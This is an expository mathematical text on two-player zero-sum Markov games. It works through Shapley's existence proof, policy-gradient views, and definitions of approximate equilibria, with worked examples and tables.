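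This reasoning applies to every game with one live state, however many actions it has. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) identify such games with the "ratio game" that von Neumann studied in 1945. Its payoff is the expected immediate payoff divided by the probability that the game stops in the current round. Both are bilinear, so if one player's strategy is fixed, the payoff is a ratio of two linear functions of the other's strategy. Such a ratio is both quasi-concave and quasi-convex when its denominator is positive, as it is here.

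### Quasi-concavity fails with more states

With more live states, even the weaker condition can fail. Consider a game with γ = 1/2 in which the minimizer has no choices. From a start state, the maximizer moves to a left state or a right state for no reward. In each of these states, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and then the game ends.

Let x be the probability of going left, and let y and z be the probabilities of choosing the paying action in the left and right states. The value from the start is

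V = ½ [xy + (1−x)z].

One policy goes left, the other goes right, and each would choose the rewarded action only in the state on its own side.

| Policy | x | y | z | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, paying action only there | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right, paying action only there | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| State-by-state average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The average has a lower value than either policy, so V is not quasi-concave. Each original policy moves to the state where it picks the rewarded action. Averaging the probabilities separately in each state breaks this match, so half the time the maximizer picks the action that gives no reward in the state it reaches.

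Max-min and min-max are still equal here, at 1/2, because the minimizer has nothing to choose. The example shows only that Sion's theorem cannot prove the equality for stationary policies in general.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give a milder one-player example, in which the player has to choose correctly in two successive states to receive a reward r. If the probability of choosing correctly is 3/4 in both states, the value is 9r/16. If it is 1/4 in both, the value is r/16, and if it is 1/2 in both, the value is r/4. The value is not concave, because r/4 is below 5r/16, the average of 9r/16 and r/16. But r/4 is still above the smaller value, r/16, and a product of two probabilities is quasi-concave. In the left-right game, the value is not even quasi-concave, because there are two separate ways to succeed.

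Both policies in the left-right game are optimal from the start state, but their average is not, so the optimal policies do not form a convex set. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* lists non-convex sets of best responses as an obstacle in a wider class of games, because Kakutani's fixed-point theorem needs convex sets. Fink used that theorem for ordinary Markov games, where the set of best responses is convex if we require optimality from every state. This requirement rules out both left-right policies, since each would choose the worthless action in one state. The remaining policies use only best actions in every state, and so does any state-by-state average of them.

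### Randomizing once over complete strategies

One way to recover a bilinear payoff is to let each player choose a probability distribution over deterministic strategies, draw one strategy from it before the game, and then follow that strategy. A deterministic strategy here specifies an action for every possible history.

In the running example, a strategy amounts to a number k, the number of rounds a player plays action 1 before playing action 2, which ends the game. If k is infinite, the player never plays action 2. The players collect a payment in every round until at least one of them plays action 2. The table shows the payoffs for the first three values of k.

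| | Minimizer: k = 0 | Minimizer: k = 1 | Minimizer: k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: k = 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Maximizer: k = 1** | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| **Maximizer: k = 2** | 0 | 1 | 7/4 |

If the players draw their strategies at random, the expected payoff is an average of the table's entries and is linear in each player's probabilities. The full table is infinite, so von Neumann's theorem does not cover it, and some infinite games have no value. The discounted game does have one. Discounting makes the expected payoff continuous, because two strategies that agree for the first H rounds have payoffs against a given opponent that differ by at most 2γᴴM/(1−γ), where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. The set of mixtures is compact because each history offers only finitely many actions. Sorin calls games with these two properties the "compact case", and Renault obtains the value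 of the discounted game from a variant of Sion's theorem.

The players must be able to randomize over strategies that depend on past play. Suppose they randomize only over the two deterministic stationary policies, with payoff 2 if both always play action 1, 1 if both always play action 2, and 0 otherwise. The maximizer's best mixture then plays "always action 1" with probability 1/3. It guarantees 2/3 against those two policies, which is more than the value of the game. But a minimizer who plays action 1 once and then action 2 holds the average payoff to 1/3, since the payoff is 1 against "always action 1" and 0 against "always action 2". If the game continues after the first round, the minimizer knows which policy the maximizer drew.

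Kuhn's theorem lets us convert any mixture of complete strategies into a policy that randomizes in each round, so the max-min and min-max values are also equal for history-dependent policies. The converted policy need not be stationary. In the running example, one optimal mixture draws k = 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of about 0.562, 0.246 and 0.108, and the probabilities keep shrinking by the same factor for larger k. This mixture is equivalent to the stationary policy p = 0.438. The compactness argument shows that an optimal mixture exists, but not that any optimal mixture is equivalent to a stationary policy.

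### Cutting the game off after H rounds

We can also avoid infinite tables by ignoring all payoffs after the first H rounds. These add up to at most

e = γᴴM + γᴴ⁺¹M + … = γᴴM/(1−γ)

in absolute value, whatever the players do. The shortened game has finitely many deterministic strategies, so it is a matrix game, and by von Neumann's theorem it has a value v_H. Renault uses this reduction for games with a fixed number of rounds.

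A maximizer who plays optimally in the shortened game, and arbitrarily afterwards, gets at least v_H − e in the full game. A minimizer who does the same pays at most v_H + e. Hence

v_H − e ≤ max-min value ≤ min-max value ≤ v_H + e.

The max-min and min-max values differ by at most 2e, and neither depends on H. Since e shrinks to zero as H grows, the two values are equal.

In the running example, the shortened games with one, two and three rounds have values of 1/2, 5/9 (about 0.5556) and 23/41 (about 0.5610). The full game has a value of 0.5616, so the actual error is much smaller than the bound, which is still 1/4 after three rounds. The approximation needs far more rounds when the players are more patient. With M = 1, e falls below 0.01 after eight rounds when γ = 1/2, but only after 917 when γ = 0.99.

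The matrices also grow extremely fast. In a game with a single state and two actions per player, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories after which a player may have to choose in the first three rounds. A deterministic strategy specifies an action for each history, so each player has 2²¹, about 2.1 million, such strategies. The argument proves that the values are equal, but it isn't a practical way to compute them.

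Optimal play in the shortened games depends on how many rounds are left, so it is not stationary. In the running example, the maximizer plays action 1 with probability 18/41 when three rounds are left, 4/9 when two are left, and 1/2 in the last round. Action 1 becomes more attractive to the maximizer near the end because the minimizer faces less future payment and does less to avoid it.

So both arguments leave a question open. Against a stationary policy, the opponent has a stationary best response, so limiting the opponent to stationary policies does not change what a stationary policy guarantees. But limiting our own choice may lower our best guarantee. From what we have proved so far, we can conclude only that

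max-min over stationary policies ≤ V\* ≤ min-max over stationary policies.

With deterministic stationary policies, the corresponding numbers are 0, 0.5616 and 1. To prove that the max-min and min-max values are equal for randomized stationary policies, we need an argument that uses the structure of the game.

### How work on policy gradients treats the problem

Policy gradient methods repeatedly change the action probabilities in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. They usually work with stationary policies, so they have to optimize V even though it is generally not convex in the minimizing player's policy or concave in the maximizing player's. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) describes the search for an equilibrium in policy parameters as "in general nonconvex-nonconcave", and notes that finding equilibria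 in such problems is NP-hard in the worst case. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, explain that the usual tools of minimax optimization do not apply, because those tools require the payoff to be convex or concave in at least one player's policy.

Markov games have a property that most such problems lack, called gradient domination. If one player's policy is fixed and no small change to the other player's policy gives a first-order gain, then that policy is already a best response. Agarwal and colleagues proved this for one player, and Daskalakis and colleagues proved a version for both sides of a zero-sum game. In the left-right game, the state-by-state average earns only 1/4, but a small increase in y or z immediately raises that payoff.

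The property requires play to start in every state with positive probability, or at least to reach the important ones. Suppose the right state's good action gives a reward of 2 instead of 1, and play always begins at the start state. A policy that goes left and chooses the good action only in the left state earns 1/2, although going right and choosing the good action there would earn 1. Going right slightly more often lowers the payoff, because the policy would choose the worthless action there. Improving the choice in the right state has no effect, because play never reaches it. The policy is therefore a local maximum but not a global one. If play sometimes begins in the right state, improving the choice there immediately raises the payoff, so the policy is no longer a local maximum.

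The guarantee weakens as the smallest starting probability, ρ, falls. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) bounds a player's distance from the best-response payoff by the largest available first-order gain times 2√2/((1−γ)ρ). With γ = 1/2 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 566.

Gradient domination also depends on how the opponent's choices in different states are related. In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the property can fail for such problems. It holds if the permitted sets are convex and compact and the adversary chooses separately in each state, as the minimizer does in a Markov game.

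Kalogiannis and colleagues attribute the good behaviour to "hidden" convexity. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records the discounted share of time spent on each action in each state. Against a fixed opponent, the payoff of an ordinary Markov game is linear in this measure. Averaging the occupancy measures of the two policies in the left-right game gives the occupancy measure of a policy that goes each way half the time and always chooses the rewarded action. Its payoff is 1/2, the same as that of each original policy.

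Von Neumann's theorem still does not apply. Minimax theorems require each player to choose from a fixed set, but the occupancy measures available to one player depend on the other's policy. In the running example, the maximizer can stay in the live state only if the minimizer also plays action 1. Kalogiannis and colleagues therefore keep the policies as the players' choices and use hidden convexity only to prove gradient domination.

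*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* gives a proof that justifies the swap for stationary policies and covers ordinary Markov games as a special case. The proof uses a map that takes any pair of stationary policies, moves each player's policy a small step along that player's own gradient, and replaces the result with the nearest valid policy. This map is continuous and sends a compact convex set to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair unchanged. At that pair, neither player has a first-order gain. If every state has positive starting probability, gradient domination makes each policy a best response to the other. The pair is then a Nash equilibrium, and hence a saddle point, so the max-min and min-max values over stationary policies are equal.

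*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) credits the result to Shapley, whose 1953 proof solves one matrix game per state and so does not depend on the shape of V.

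## How did Shapley prove that an equilibrium exists?

Shapley's proof assigns each state a number that represents the worth of all play from that state onward. If the players knew these numbers for every possible next state, the current round would be an ordinary matrix game, which von Neumann's theorem would solve. But a state's worth depends on how the players will behave there, so the argument seems circular. Shapley showed that there is exactly one list of numbers in which each state's number equals the value of the matrix game built from the list, and that this list is the value of the Markov game.

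Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists for finite games in the stopping form. The proof below uses the discounted form. Replacing γ with 1−σ, where σ is the smallest stopping probability, gives his version.

### The local matrix game

Let V be any guess at the values, with one number V(s) per state. The local matrix game at s, which we write G_s(V), has a row for each of the maximizer's actions, a column for each of the minimizer's, and the entries

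r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′).

The players play only one round, and a step later the maximizer receives V(s′) instead of the payoffs from the rest of the game. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, Raghavan asks the reader to imagine that God has promised each player to take over after the first choice.

The Shapley operator T replaces the guess V by the values of these matrix games:

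(TV)(s) = val G_s(V).

A fixed point of T is a list V with TV = V. If the players expect V from the next round on, they also get V from this round on.

In the running example, the ended state is worth 0, so a guess is a single number V for the live state. The local matrix game is

| | Minimizer: action 1 | Minimizer: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: action 1** | 1 + V/2 | 0 |
| **Maximizer: action 2** | 0 | 1 |

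As long as 1 + V/2 is positive, the maximizer can make both columns pay the same by playing action 1 with probability 1/(2 + V/2). Both then pay

**T(V) = (1 + V/2) / (2 + V/2),**

and the minimizer can hold the payoff to the same number in the same way.

### Why T has exactly one fixed point

The proof starts with a fact about matrix games: the value changes by no more than the largest change in the entries. Let B and C be matrices of the same size whose corresponding entries differ by at most d. Then no entry of C exceeds the corresponding entry of B + d, the matrix we get by adding d to every entry of B. Raising entries cannot lower the value, because the maximizer's old strategy still guarantees at least as much as before. Adding d everywhere raises the value by exactly d, because every pair of strategies now pays d more. So val(C) ≤ val(B) + d. Exchanging B and C gives the opposite bound,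 and together

|val(B) − val(C)| ≤ d.

The value often changes much less than the entries. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has value 1/2, and changing its top left entry from 1 to 2 raises the value only to 2/3.

Now take two guesses V and W, and write ‖V − W‖ for the largest difference between them at any state. The matrices G_s(V) and G_s(W) contain the same immediate payoffs, so their entries differ only by

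γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a,b) [V(s′) − W(s′)].

The probabilities add up to 1, so this is at most γ‖V − W‖ in absolute value. By the fact about matrix games, the values differ by no more than that, at any state:

**‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.**

A map with this property, for some factor below 1, is a contraction. Shapley's form has no γ, but the probabilities of reaching another live state add up to at most 1−σ, and Kalogiannis shows that the same calculation then gives the factor 1−σ. Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, needs only two properties of the undiscounted operator: raising V never lowers the result, and adding a constant to V raises the result by at most that constant. Any discounted operator built from such a map is a contraction.

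To find a fixed point, we start from any guess V₀ and apply T repeatedly. If the first step moves the guess by D, the next moves it by at most γD, the one after by at most γ²D, and so on. All the steps after the first n add up to at most γⁿD/(1−γ), so the guesses converge to some V\*. Since T is continuous, TV\* = V\*.

There cannot be another. If V and W are both fixed points, then

‖V − W‖ = ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖,

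which is possible only if ‖V − W‖ = 0.

Without discounting, the equation can have many solutions. Sorin gives a game that leads to a local matrix with rows (V, 0) and (1, V). The value of this matrix is V for any V between 0 and 1, so every such number solves the equation. If γ = 1/2, the entries V become V/2, and only V = 0 solves it.

### Solving the equation TV = V

Shapley pointed out two special cases. One is a repeated matrix game, which has a single state and the same stopping probability after every outcome. In discounted form, each entry of the local matrix is the immediate payoff from a matrix A plus the same constant γV, so the equation becomes V = val(A) + γV. The solution is V = val(A)/(1−γ), and the players repeat their optimal strategies for A. If every outcome of the running example led to another round, the value would be (1/2)/(1−1/2) = 1, and both players would toss a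 fair coin each time.

In the other special case, the minimizer has only one action in each state, and TV = V becomes Bellman's equation for a Markov decision process.

The running example belongs to neither case. Its equation is

V = (1 + V/2) / (2 + V/2), or V² + 3V − 2 = 0,

and the positive solution is

**V\* = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616.**

The quadratic's other root, about −3.56, is not a fixed point of T. At this root, 1 + V/2 is negative, so the formula for T no longer applies. The maximizer plays action 2, the minimizer plays action 1, and the value of the local game is 0.

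With V\* in the matrix, the maximizer plays action 1 with probability

p = 1/(2 + V\*/2) = (5 − √17)/2 ≈ 0.438,

and because the matrix is symmetric, the minimizer uses the same probability q.

Applying T repeatedly to the guess 0 gives 1/2, 5/9, 23/41 and 105/187, or about 0.5, 0.5556, 0.5610 and 0.5615. The first three are the values we found earlier for the game cut off after one, two and three rounds. In general, applying T to the guess 0 H times gives the value of the game with H rounds, because the guess 0 means that there are no payoffs after the last round. Each application requires solving one small matrix game per state, whereas the table of complete strategies for three rounds can have millions of rows.

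A bad first guess does little harm. Starting from 10, we get about 0.857, 0.588, 0.564 and 0.562.

### From the fixed point to a saddle point

We still have to connect V\* to the long game. By von Neumann's theorem, each player has an optimal mixed strategy in each matrix game G_s(V\*). Let μ\* be the stationary policy that plays an optimal strategy for the maximizer in G_s(V\*) at every state s, and let ν\* be the corresponding policy for the minimizer.

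Suppose the maximizer plays μ\* and the minimizer plays any stationary policy ν, and let r and P be the expected payoffs and transition matrix of this pair. In each state, μ\* guarantees at least V\*(s) in the local game, whatever mixture of columns the minimizer chooses. Hence

V\* ≤ r + γPV\*.

As in the one-action test for deviations, we can substitute the right side for V\* again and again without breaking the inequality. The right side converges to V(μ\*,ν), so V\* ≤ V(μ\*,ν). In the same way, if the minimizer plays ν\*, every stationary μ satisfies r + γPV\* ≤ V\*, and so V(μ,ν\*) ≤ V\*. Setting μ = μ\* and ν = ν\* gives V(μ\*,ν\*) = V\*, and therefore

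**V(μ,ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*,ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*,ν).**

Vrieze gives the proof in this form. It also covers opponents who use the whole history, because an opponent facing a fixed stationary policy has a stationary best response.

So both players have optimal stationary policies, and the max-min and min-max values over stationary policies both equal V\*, which settles the question that the cut-off games left open. The players never need to see each other's actions, because μ\* and ν\* use only the current state. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, contrast this with the undiscounted theory, where the existence of the value depends on the players observing past payoffs.

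### Where max and min change places

The proof swaps max and min only inside the local matrix games. For each state,

max over x of min over y of xᵀG_s(V\*)y = min over y of max over x of xᵀG_s(V\*)y,

where x and y are the players' mixed strategies for that state alone. The payoff here is bilinear, so von Neumann's theorem applies. The swap is valid for the whole game because the contraction supplies a V\* that is consistent across all states, and monotonicity extends the one-round inequalities to infinitely many rounds. At no point does the proof require V(μ,ν) to be concave or convex.

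In the running example, the local payoff is

pq(1 + V\*/2) + (1−p)(1−q),

where V\*/2 ≈ 0.2808 is a constant. Against q = 1 this is 1.2808p, a straight line. Unlike in V(p,1), a change in p here affects only the current round.

In the left-right game, the local game at the start state likewise uses the constants V\*(left) = 1 and V\*(right) = 1 in place of y and z, the probabilities of choosing the paying actions later. The payoff ½[xy + (1−x)z] becomes ½[x + (1−x)], which is 1/2 for every x.

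### Shapley's own argument

Shapley proved the saddle-point inequalities differently, and Kalogiannis reconstructs his proof. We change the rules so that the game stops after t rounds and the minimizer then makes a final payment of V\*(s), where s is the state at that point.

In the last round of this modified game, the players face the local matrix game G_s(V\*), so μ\* guarantees the maximizer V\*(s). One round earlier, the future is therefore worth at least V\* to the maximizer, so the players face a game at least as good for the maximizer as G_s(V\*), and μ\* again guarantees V\*(s). By the same argument for each earlier round, μ\* guarantees V\* from the start of the modified game.

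Now we restore the original rules. Taking away the final payment costs the maximizer at most γᵗ times the largest entry of V\* in absolute value. The rounds that follow can cost at most γᵗM/(1−γ) more, where M is the largest single payoff in absolute value. So in the original game μ\* guarantees at least

V\* − γᵗ(‖V\*‖ + M/(1−γ)).

The policy μ\* does not depend on t, so we can let t go to infinity. The subtracted term then goes to zero, so μ\* guarantees V\*. In the running example, the term is (0.5616 + 2)/1024, or about 0.0025, when t = 10.

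This argument covers history-dependent opponents directly, because after any history the minimizer's next action has some probability distribution, and μ\* guarantees at least the value of the local game against every distribution. Vrieze's version first handles stationary opponents and then needs the separate result about best responses to cover history-dependent ones. But it also gives a comparison between V\* and the value of any stationary pair, which we use below to find all the optimal stationary policies.

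Renault works in the opposite order. He first obtains the value from a variant of Sion's theorem by letting players randomize over complete strategies. He then shows that this value must satisfy TV = V, because a player can use an optimal strategy of the local game now and play optimally afterwards. The fixed-point equation then gives stationary policies, which Sion's theorem alone does not.

### A proof by minimization

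Vrieze also proves existence without a contraction. He has the minimizer look for the lowest ceiling on the payoff. The problem is to choose a stationary policy ν and a list V so that the sum of the V(s) is as small as possible, subject to

r^ν(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P^ν(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≤ V(s) for every state s and action a.

These are the inequalities of the one-action test for deviations, except that V need not be the value of any pair of policies. If they hold, the maximizer cannot earn more than V against ν.

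A lowest ceiling exists because we can confine the search to a compact set. At the minimum, the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which generalize Lagrange's method to inequalities, attach a non-negative weight to each constraint, with one constraint for each state and action of the maximizer. If we scale the weights to add up to 1 in every state, they form a stationary policy for the maximizer, and Vrieze shows that this policy guarantees V. The minimizer's ceiling and the maximizer's guarantee are therefore equal.

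For the live state of the running example, the constraints are

q(1 + V/2) ≤ V and 1 − q ≤ V.

With q = 1/2, the lowest possible V is 2/3. Lowering q to 0.438 reduces it to 0.5616, where both constraints hold with equality. Lowering q further would raise 1 − q, and the lowest possible V would rise with it. The weights on the constraints are in the ratio 1 to 1.2808, so the maximizer plays action 1 with probability 1/2.2808 ≈ 0.438, as before.

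Rothblum had proposed this problem in 1979 as a way to compute solutions, but assumed that they exist. The problem is not convex because its constraints contain products of ν and V, but Vrieze proves that every local minimum is global.

### All the optimal stationary policies

A policy built from optimal strategies of the local games is optimal. Vrieze proves the converse for stationary policies, so a stationary policy μ is optimal at every state exactly when μ(·|s) is optimal in G_s(V\*) for every s.

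To prove the remaining direction, suppose that μ fails to be optimal in the local game at some state z. Then the minimizer has an action that holds the local payoff at z strictly below V\*(z). Let ν be the policy that uses this action at z and follows ν\* everywhere else, where it holds the local payoff to at most V\*(s). If r and P belong to the pair (μ,ν), then

r + γPV\* ≤ V\*, with strict inequality at z.

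By the same repeated substitution as before, V(μ,ν) ≤ V\*. At z we can say more, because

V(μ,ν)(z) = r(z) + γ(PV(μ,ν))(z) ≤ r(z) + γ(PV\*)(z) < V\*(z).

So μ does not guarantee V\*(z), and it is not optimal from z.

The two left-right policies are optimal from the start state but not at every state, because each fails in the local game on the side it avoids.

By the theorem, a player can choose any optimal strategy for the local game in each state, independently of the choices in other states. The optimal strategies of a matrix game form a convex set, so the optimal stationary policies do too, although V is not concave.

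The local games must be built from V\*. In the running example, the game built from the guess 0 has the optimal strategy p = 1/2, but this policy guarantees only 1/2 in the full game.

We can also use the theorem to construct games with a known answer. Vrieze starts from a desired value V and picks, for each state, a matrix K_s with val(K_s) = V(s). He then sets the immediate payoffs to

r(s,a,b) = K_s(a,b) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′).

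The local games built from V are then the matrices K_s, so V is the fixed point. To give the running example the value 1, we can start with the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose value is 1. Play continues only after a match on action 1, so we subtract 1/2 from that entry alone. A match on action 1 then pays 3/2, and a match on action 2 pays 2. In equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin in every round.

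### Turn-based games have deterministic equilibria

In a turn-based game, at most one player has more than one action available in each state. Raghavan calls this a game of perfect information and credits Shapley with the result that both players have optimal deterministic stationary policies in such a game.

In a state where only the maximizer has a choice, the local matrix has a single column, its value is its largest entry, and choosing that entry's row is optimal. In a state where only the minimizer has a choice, the matrix has a single row, and choosing the column with the smallest entry is optimal. If only one player has a choice in each state, combining these choices across states gives a deterministic equilibrium.

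For example, let γ = 1/2 and consider two states.

- In state X, the maximizer either takes 1 and ends the game, or takes nothing and moves to Y.
- In state Y, the minimizer either pays 3 and ends the game, or pays 1 and returns to X.

The fixed-point equations are

V(X) = max(1, V(Y)/2) and V(Y) = min(3, 1 + V(X)/2),

and their solution is V\*(X) = 1, V\*(Y) = 3/2. In X the maximizer takes the 1, since waiting is worth only 3/4. In Y the minimizer pays 1 and returns, which costs 3/2 in total instead of 3.

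The argument works state by state, so in a game that mixes turn-based and simultaneous-move states, the players need to randomize only where they move simultaneously. In a fully turn-based game, the max-min and min-max values are equal even if the players may use only deterministic stationary policies. In the running example, by contrast, the same restriction gave a max-min value of 0 and a min-max value of 1.

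Raghavan notes that in turn-based games, a pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium whenever its payoff equals V\* at every state. If V(μ,ν) = V\*, then at each of the maximizer's states the chosen action has a local payoff of V\*(s), which is the largest entry in the local game, so the action is optimal. The same argument applies to the minimizer, with the smallest entry in place of the largest. With simultaneous moves, a pair can have payoff V\* without being an equilibrium, as we saw in the running example with p = 0.438 against "always action 2".

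### Rational data can give an irrational value

All the payoffs, probabilities and discount factors in the running example are rational, but its value contains √17. A matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value, because we can compute it with finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. In a Markov game, the unknown V also appears inside the matrix, so solving for it may require taking a root.

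Vrieze gives a game with γ = 4/5 and value √5. Raghavan's example resembles the running example and also has γ = 1/2, but a match on action 1 has payoff 3, a match on action 2 has payoff 1, and play continues after either match. Its value is (2√13 − 4)/3, or about 1.070. Both values are irrational, so a method restricted to finitely many arithmetic operations on the games' rational data can only approximate them.

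Some classes of games always have a solution in the same number field as their data, so rational data give a rational solution. Raghavan calls this the orderfield property. Turn-based games have it because the value of a pair of deterministic strategies, (I − γP)⁻¹r, can be computed from the data using only arithmetic.

Games in which a single player controls the transitions also have this property, even if both players must randomize. One of Raghavan's examples has two states with these payoffs, and the minimizer's action alone determines the next state.

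| | Minimizer: action 1 (next state is 1) | Minimizer: action 2 (next state is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1, maximizer's action 1** | 3 | 4 |
| **State 1, maximizer's action 2** | 7 | 0 |
| **State 2, maximizer's action 1** | 4 | 1 |
| **State 2, maximizer's action 2** | 0 | 5 |

With γ = 1/2, the values are 13/2 in state 1 and 11/2 in state 2. To check state 1, we add half of 13/2 to the left column and half of 11/2 to the right, which gives a local matrix with rows (6.25, 6.75) and (10.25, 2.75). If the minimizer tosses a fair coin, either row gives an average payoff of 6.5. If the maximizer plays action 1 with probability 15/16, either column also gives an average of 6.5. In state 2, the minimizer again tosses a fair coin, and the maximizer plays action 1 with probability 9/16.

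The solution stays rational because the future term in each entry depends only on the column. That term does not change when the maximizer mixes over the rows, so the conditions for a guarantee are linear in V and the maximizer's probabilities, with no products of the two. In the running example, whether play continues depends on both actions, so V is multiplied by p and the resulting equation is quadratic.

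The values can be irrational, but Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues prove in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games over the Field of Real Algebraic Numbers* that if the data are algebraic numbers, meaning roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, then so are the values. They also show how to construct polynomials that have the values among their roots. Such a polynomial, together with an interval that contains the value and no other root, specifies the value exactly. In the running example, the value is the root of V² + 3V − 2 between 0 and 1.

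## What counts as an approximate equilibrium?

An approximate equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain much by deviating alone. To make "much" precise, we fix a number ε ≥ 0 and loosen both saddle-point inequalities by that amount. A pair (μ,ν) is an ε-equilibrium if, at every state,

**V(μ′,ν) − ε ≤ V(μ,ν) ≤ V(μ,ν′) + ε for all policies μ′ and ν′.**

*Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for discounted games. The left inequality means the maximizer cannot gain more than ε by replacing μ, and the right means the minimizer cannot gain more than ε by replacing ν. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact equilibrium.

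### Why settle for less than an exact equilibrium?

In the running example, both players choose action 1 with probability (5 − √17)/2, which is irrational. Larger games can have values that are much harder to write exactly. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) proves that for any numbers N of states and m of actions per player, some game with rational data has a value of algebraic degree m^(N−1), so the value is not a root of any nonzero polynomial of lower degree with rational coefficients. With ten states and three actions, the degree is 3⁹ = 19,683.

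An algorithm can still output such a value exactly in the polynomial-and-interval form described earlier, as in *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (2018), but the length of this description may grow exponentially with the number of states. If we tolerate a small error, ordinary fractions are enough. Hansen and colleagues show that a player can come within any ε > 0 of the optimal guarantee with a stationary policy whose probabilities are fractions with power-of-two denominators. For a fixed number of states, the time to compute such a policy grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description and the number of digits of accuracy.

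For instance, suppose both players in the running example choose action 1 with probability 7/16. The payoff is 260/463, or about 0.5616. If either player switches to always playing action 1, the payoff becomes 0.56, and if either switches to always playing action 2, it becomes 0.5625. Neither player can gain more than 0.0016 by deviating.

The other reason to accept an approximation is that the players may not know the game exactly. Zhang and colleagues study players who can sample transitions for every state and pair of actions, and who estimate the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies. Even an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is usually only an approximate equilibrium of the real one.

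*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) gives a general bound. If all payoffs in the estimated game are within ε of the true ones, every exact equilibrium of either game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the other. In our notation, let V̂ be the value function of the estimated game, suppose that V̂ and V differ by at most ε for every pair of policies, and let (μ,ν) be an equilibrium of the estimated game. Then, for every μ′,

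V(μ′,ν) ≤ V̂(μ′,ν) + ε ≤ V̂(μ,ν) + ε ≤ V(μ,ν) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because the maximizer cannot gain by deviating in the estimated game. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to the minimizer.

Suppose we measure the payoff for a match on action 1 in the running example as 1.1 instead of 1. This raises the value of a pair by at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, so an equilibrium of the estimated game is at worst a 0.4-equilibrium of the real game. In the estimated game's equilibrium, both players choose action 1 with probability 0.418. If they play this way in the real game, neither can gain more than 0.034 by deviating, which is well below the bound of 0.4.

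### Gains, losses and the duality gap

For a pair (μ,ν), let L be the payoff that μ guarantees and U the ceiling that ν imposes:

L = min over ν′ of V(μ,ν′), U = max over μ′ of V(μ′,ν).

The duality gap of the pair is U − L. If we insert the payoff that the players actually get, the gap splits into two parts:

U − L = [U − V(μ,ν)] + [V(μ,ν) − L].

The first bracket is the most the maximizer can gain by deviating, and the second is the most the minimizer can gain. Neither can be negative, because each player could keep the current policy. The gap is therefore zero exactly when neither player can gain, that is, at an equilibrium.

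Many authors define an ε-equilibrium by requiring the duality gap, rather than each player's gain, to be at most ε, as *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) does. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the sum of all players' gains NashConv, which is the same as the duality gap in two-player zero-sum games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) uses "Nash gap" for the larger of the gains, not their sum.

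We can also split the gap at the value of the game, as Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023) do in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*:

U − L = (U − V\*) + (V\* − L).

The two parts are now the losses of the individual policies. The maximizer's loss, V\* − L, is how far its guarantee falls short of the best possible guarantee, and the minimizer's loss, U − V\*, is how far its ceiling exceeds the lowest possible ceiling. Unlike a gain, which depends on both policies, each loss depends on only one.

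If only one side needs a policy, bounding that side's loss is enough. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) calls a maximizer's policy ε-close to equilibrium if V\* − L is below ε. The algorithm also trains an opponent, but only to help the maximizer learn. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* defines an ε-equilibrium by requiring both losses to be at most ε.

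We often don't know V\*, which we need to calculate a loss. We can calculate the gap from just a best response to each policy, and finding one is a one-player problem.

### Uniform play in the running example

Suppose both players in the running example toss a fair coin in every round, so p = q = 1/2. The best responses we found earlier give U = 2/3 and L = 1/2.

| Quantity | Calculation | Approximate size |
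|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 4/7 | 0.571 |
| Maximizer's possible gain | 2/3 − 4/7 = 2/21 | 0.095 |
| Minimizer's possible gain | 4/7 − 1/2 = 1/14 | 0.071 |
| Duality gap | 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 | 0.167 |
| Loss of the maximizer's policy | V\* − 1/2 | 0.062 |
| Loss of the minimizer's policy | 2/3 − V\* | 0.105 |

With ε = 0.1, this pair is an ε-equilibrium if we bound each player's gain, but not if we bound the gap or both losses. A claim to have found a 0.1-equilibrium is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which definition it uses.

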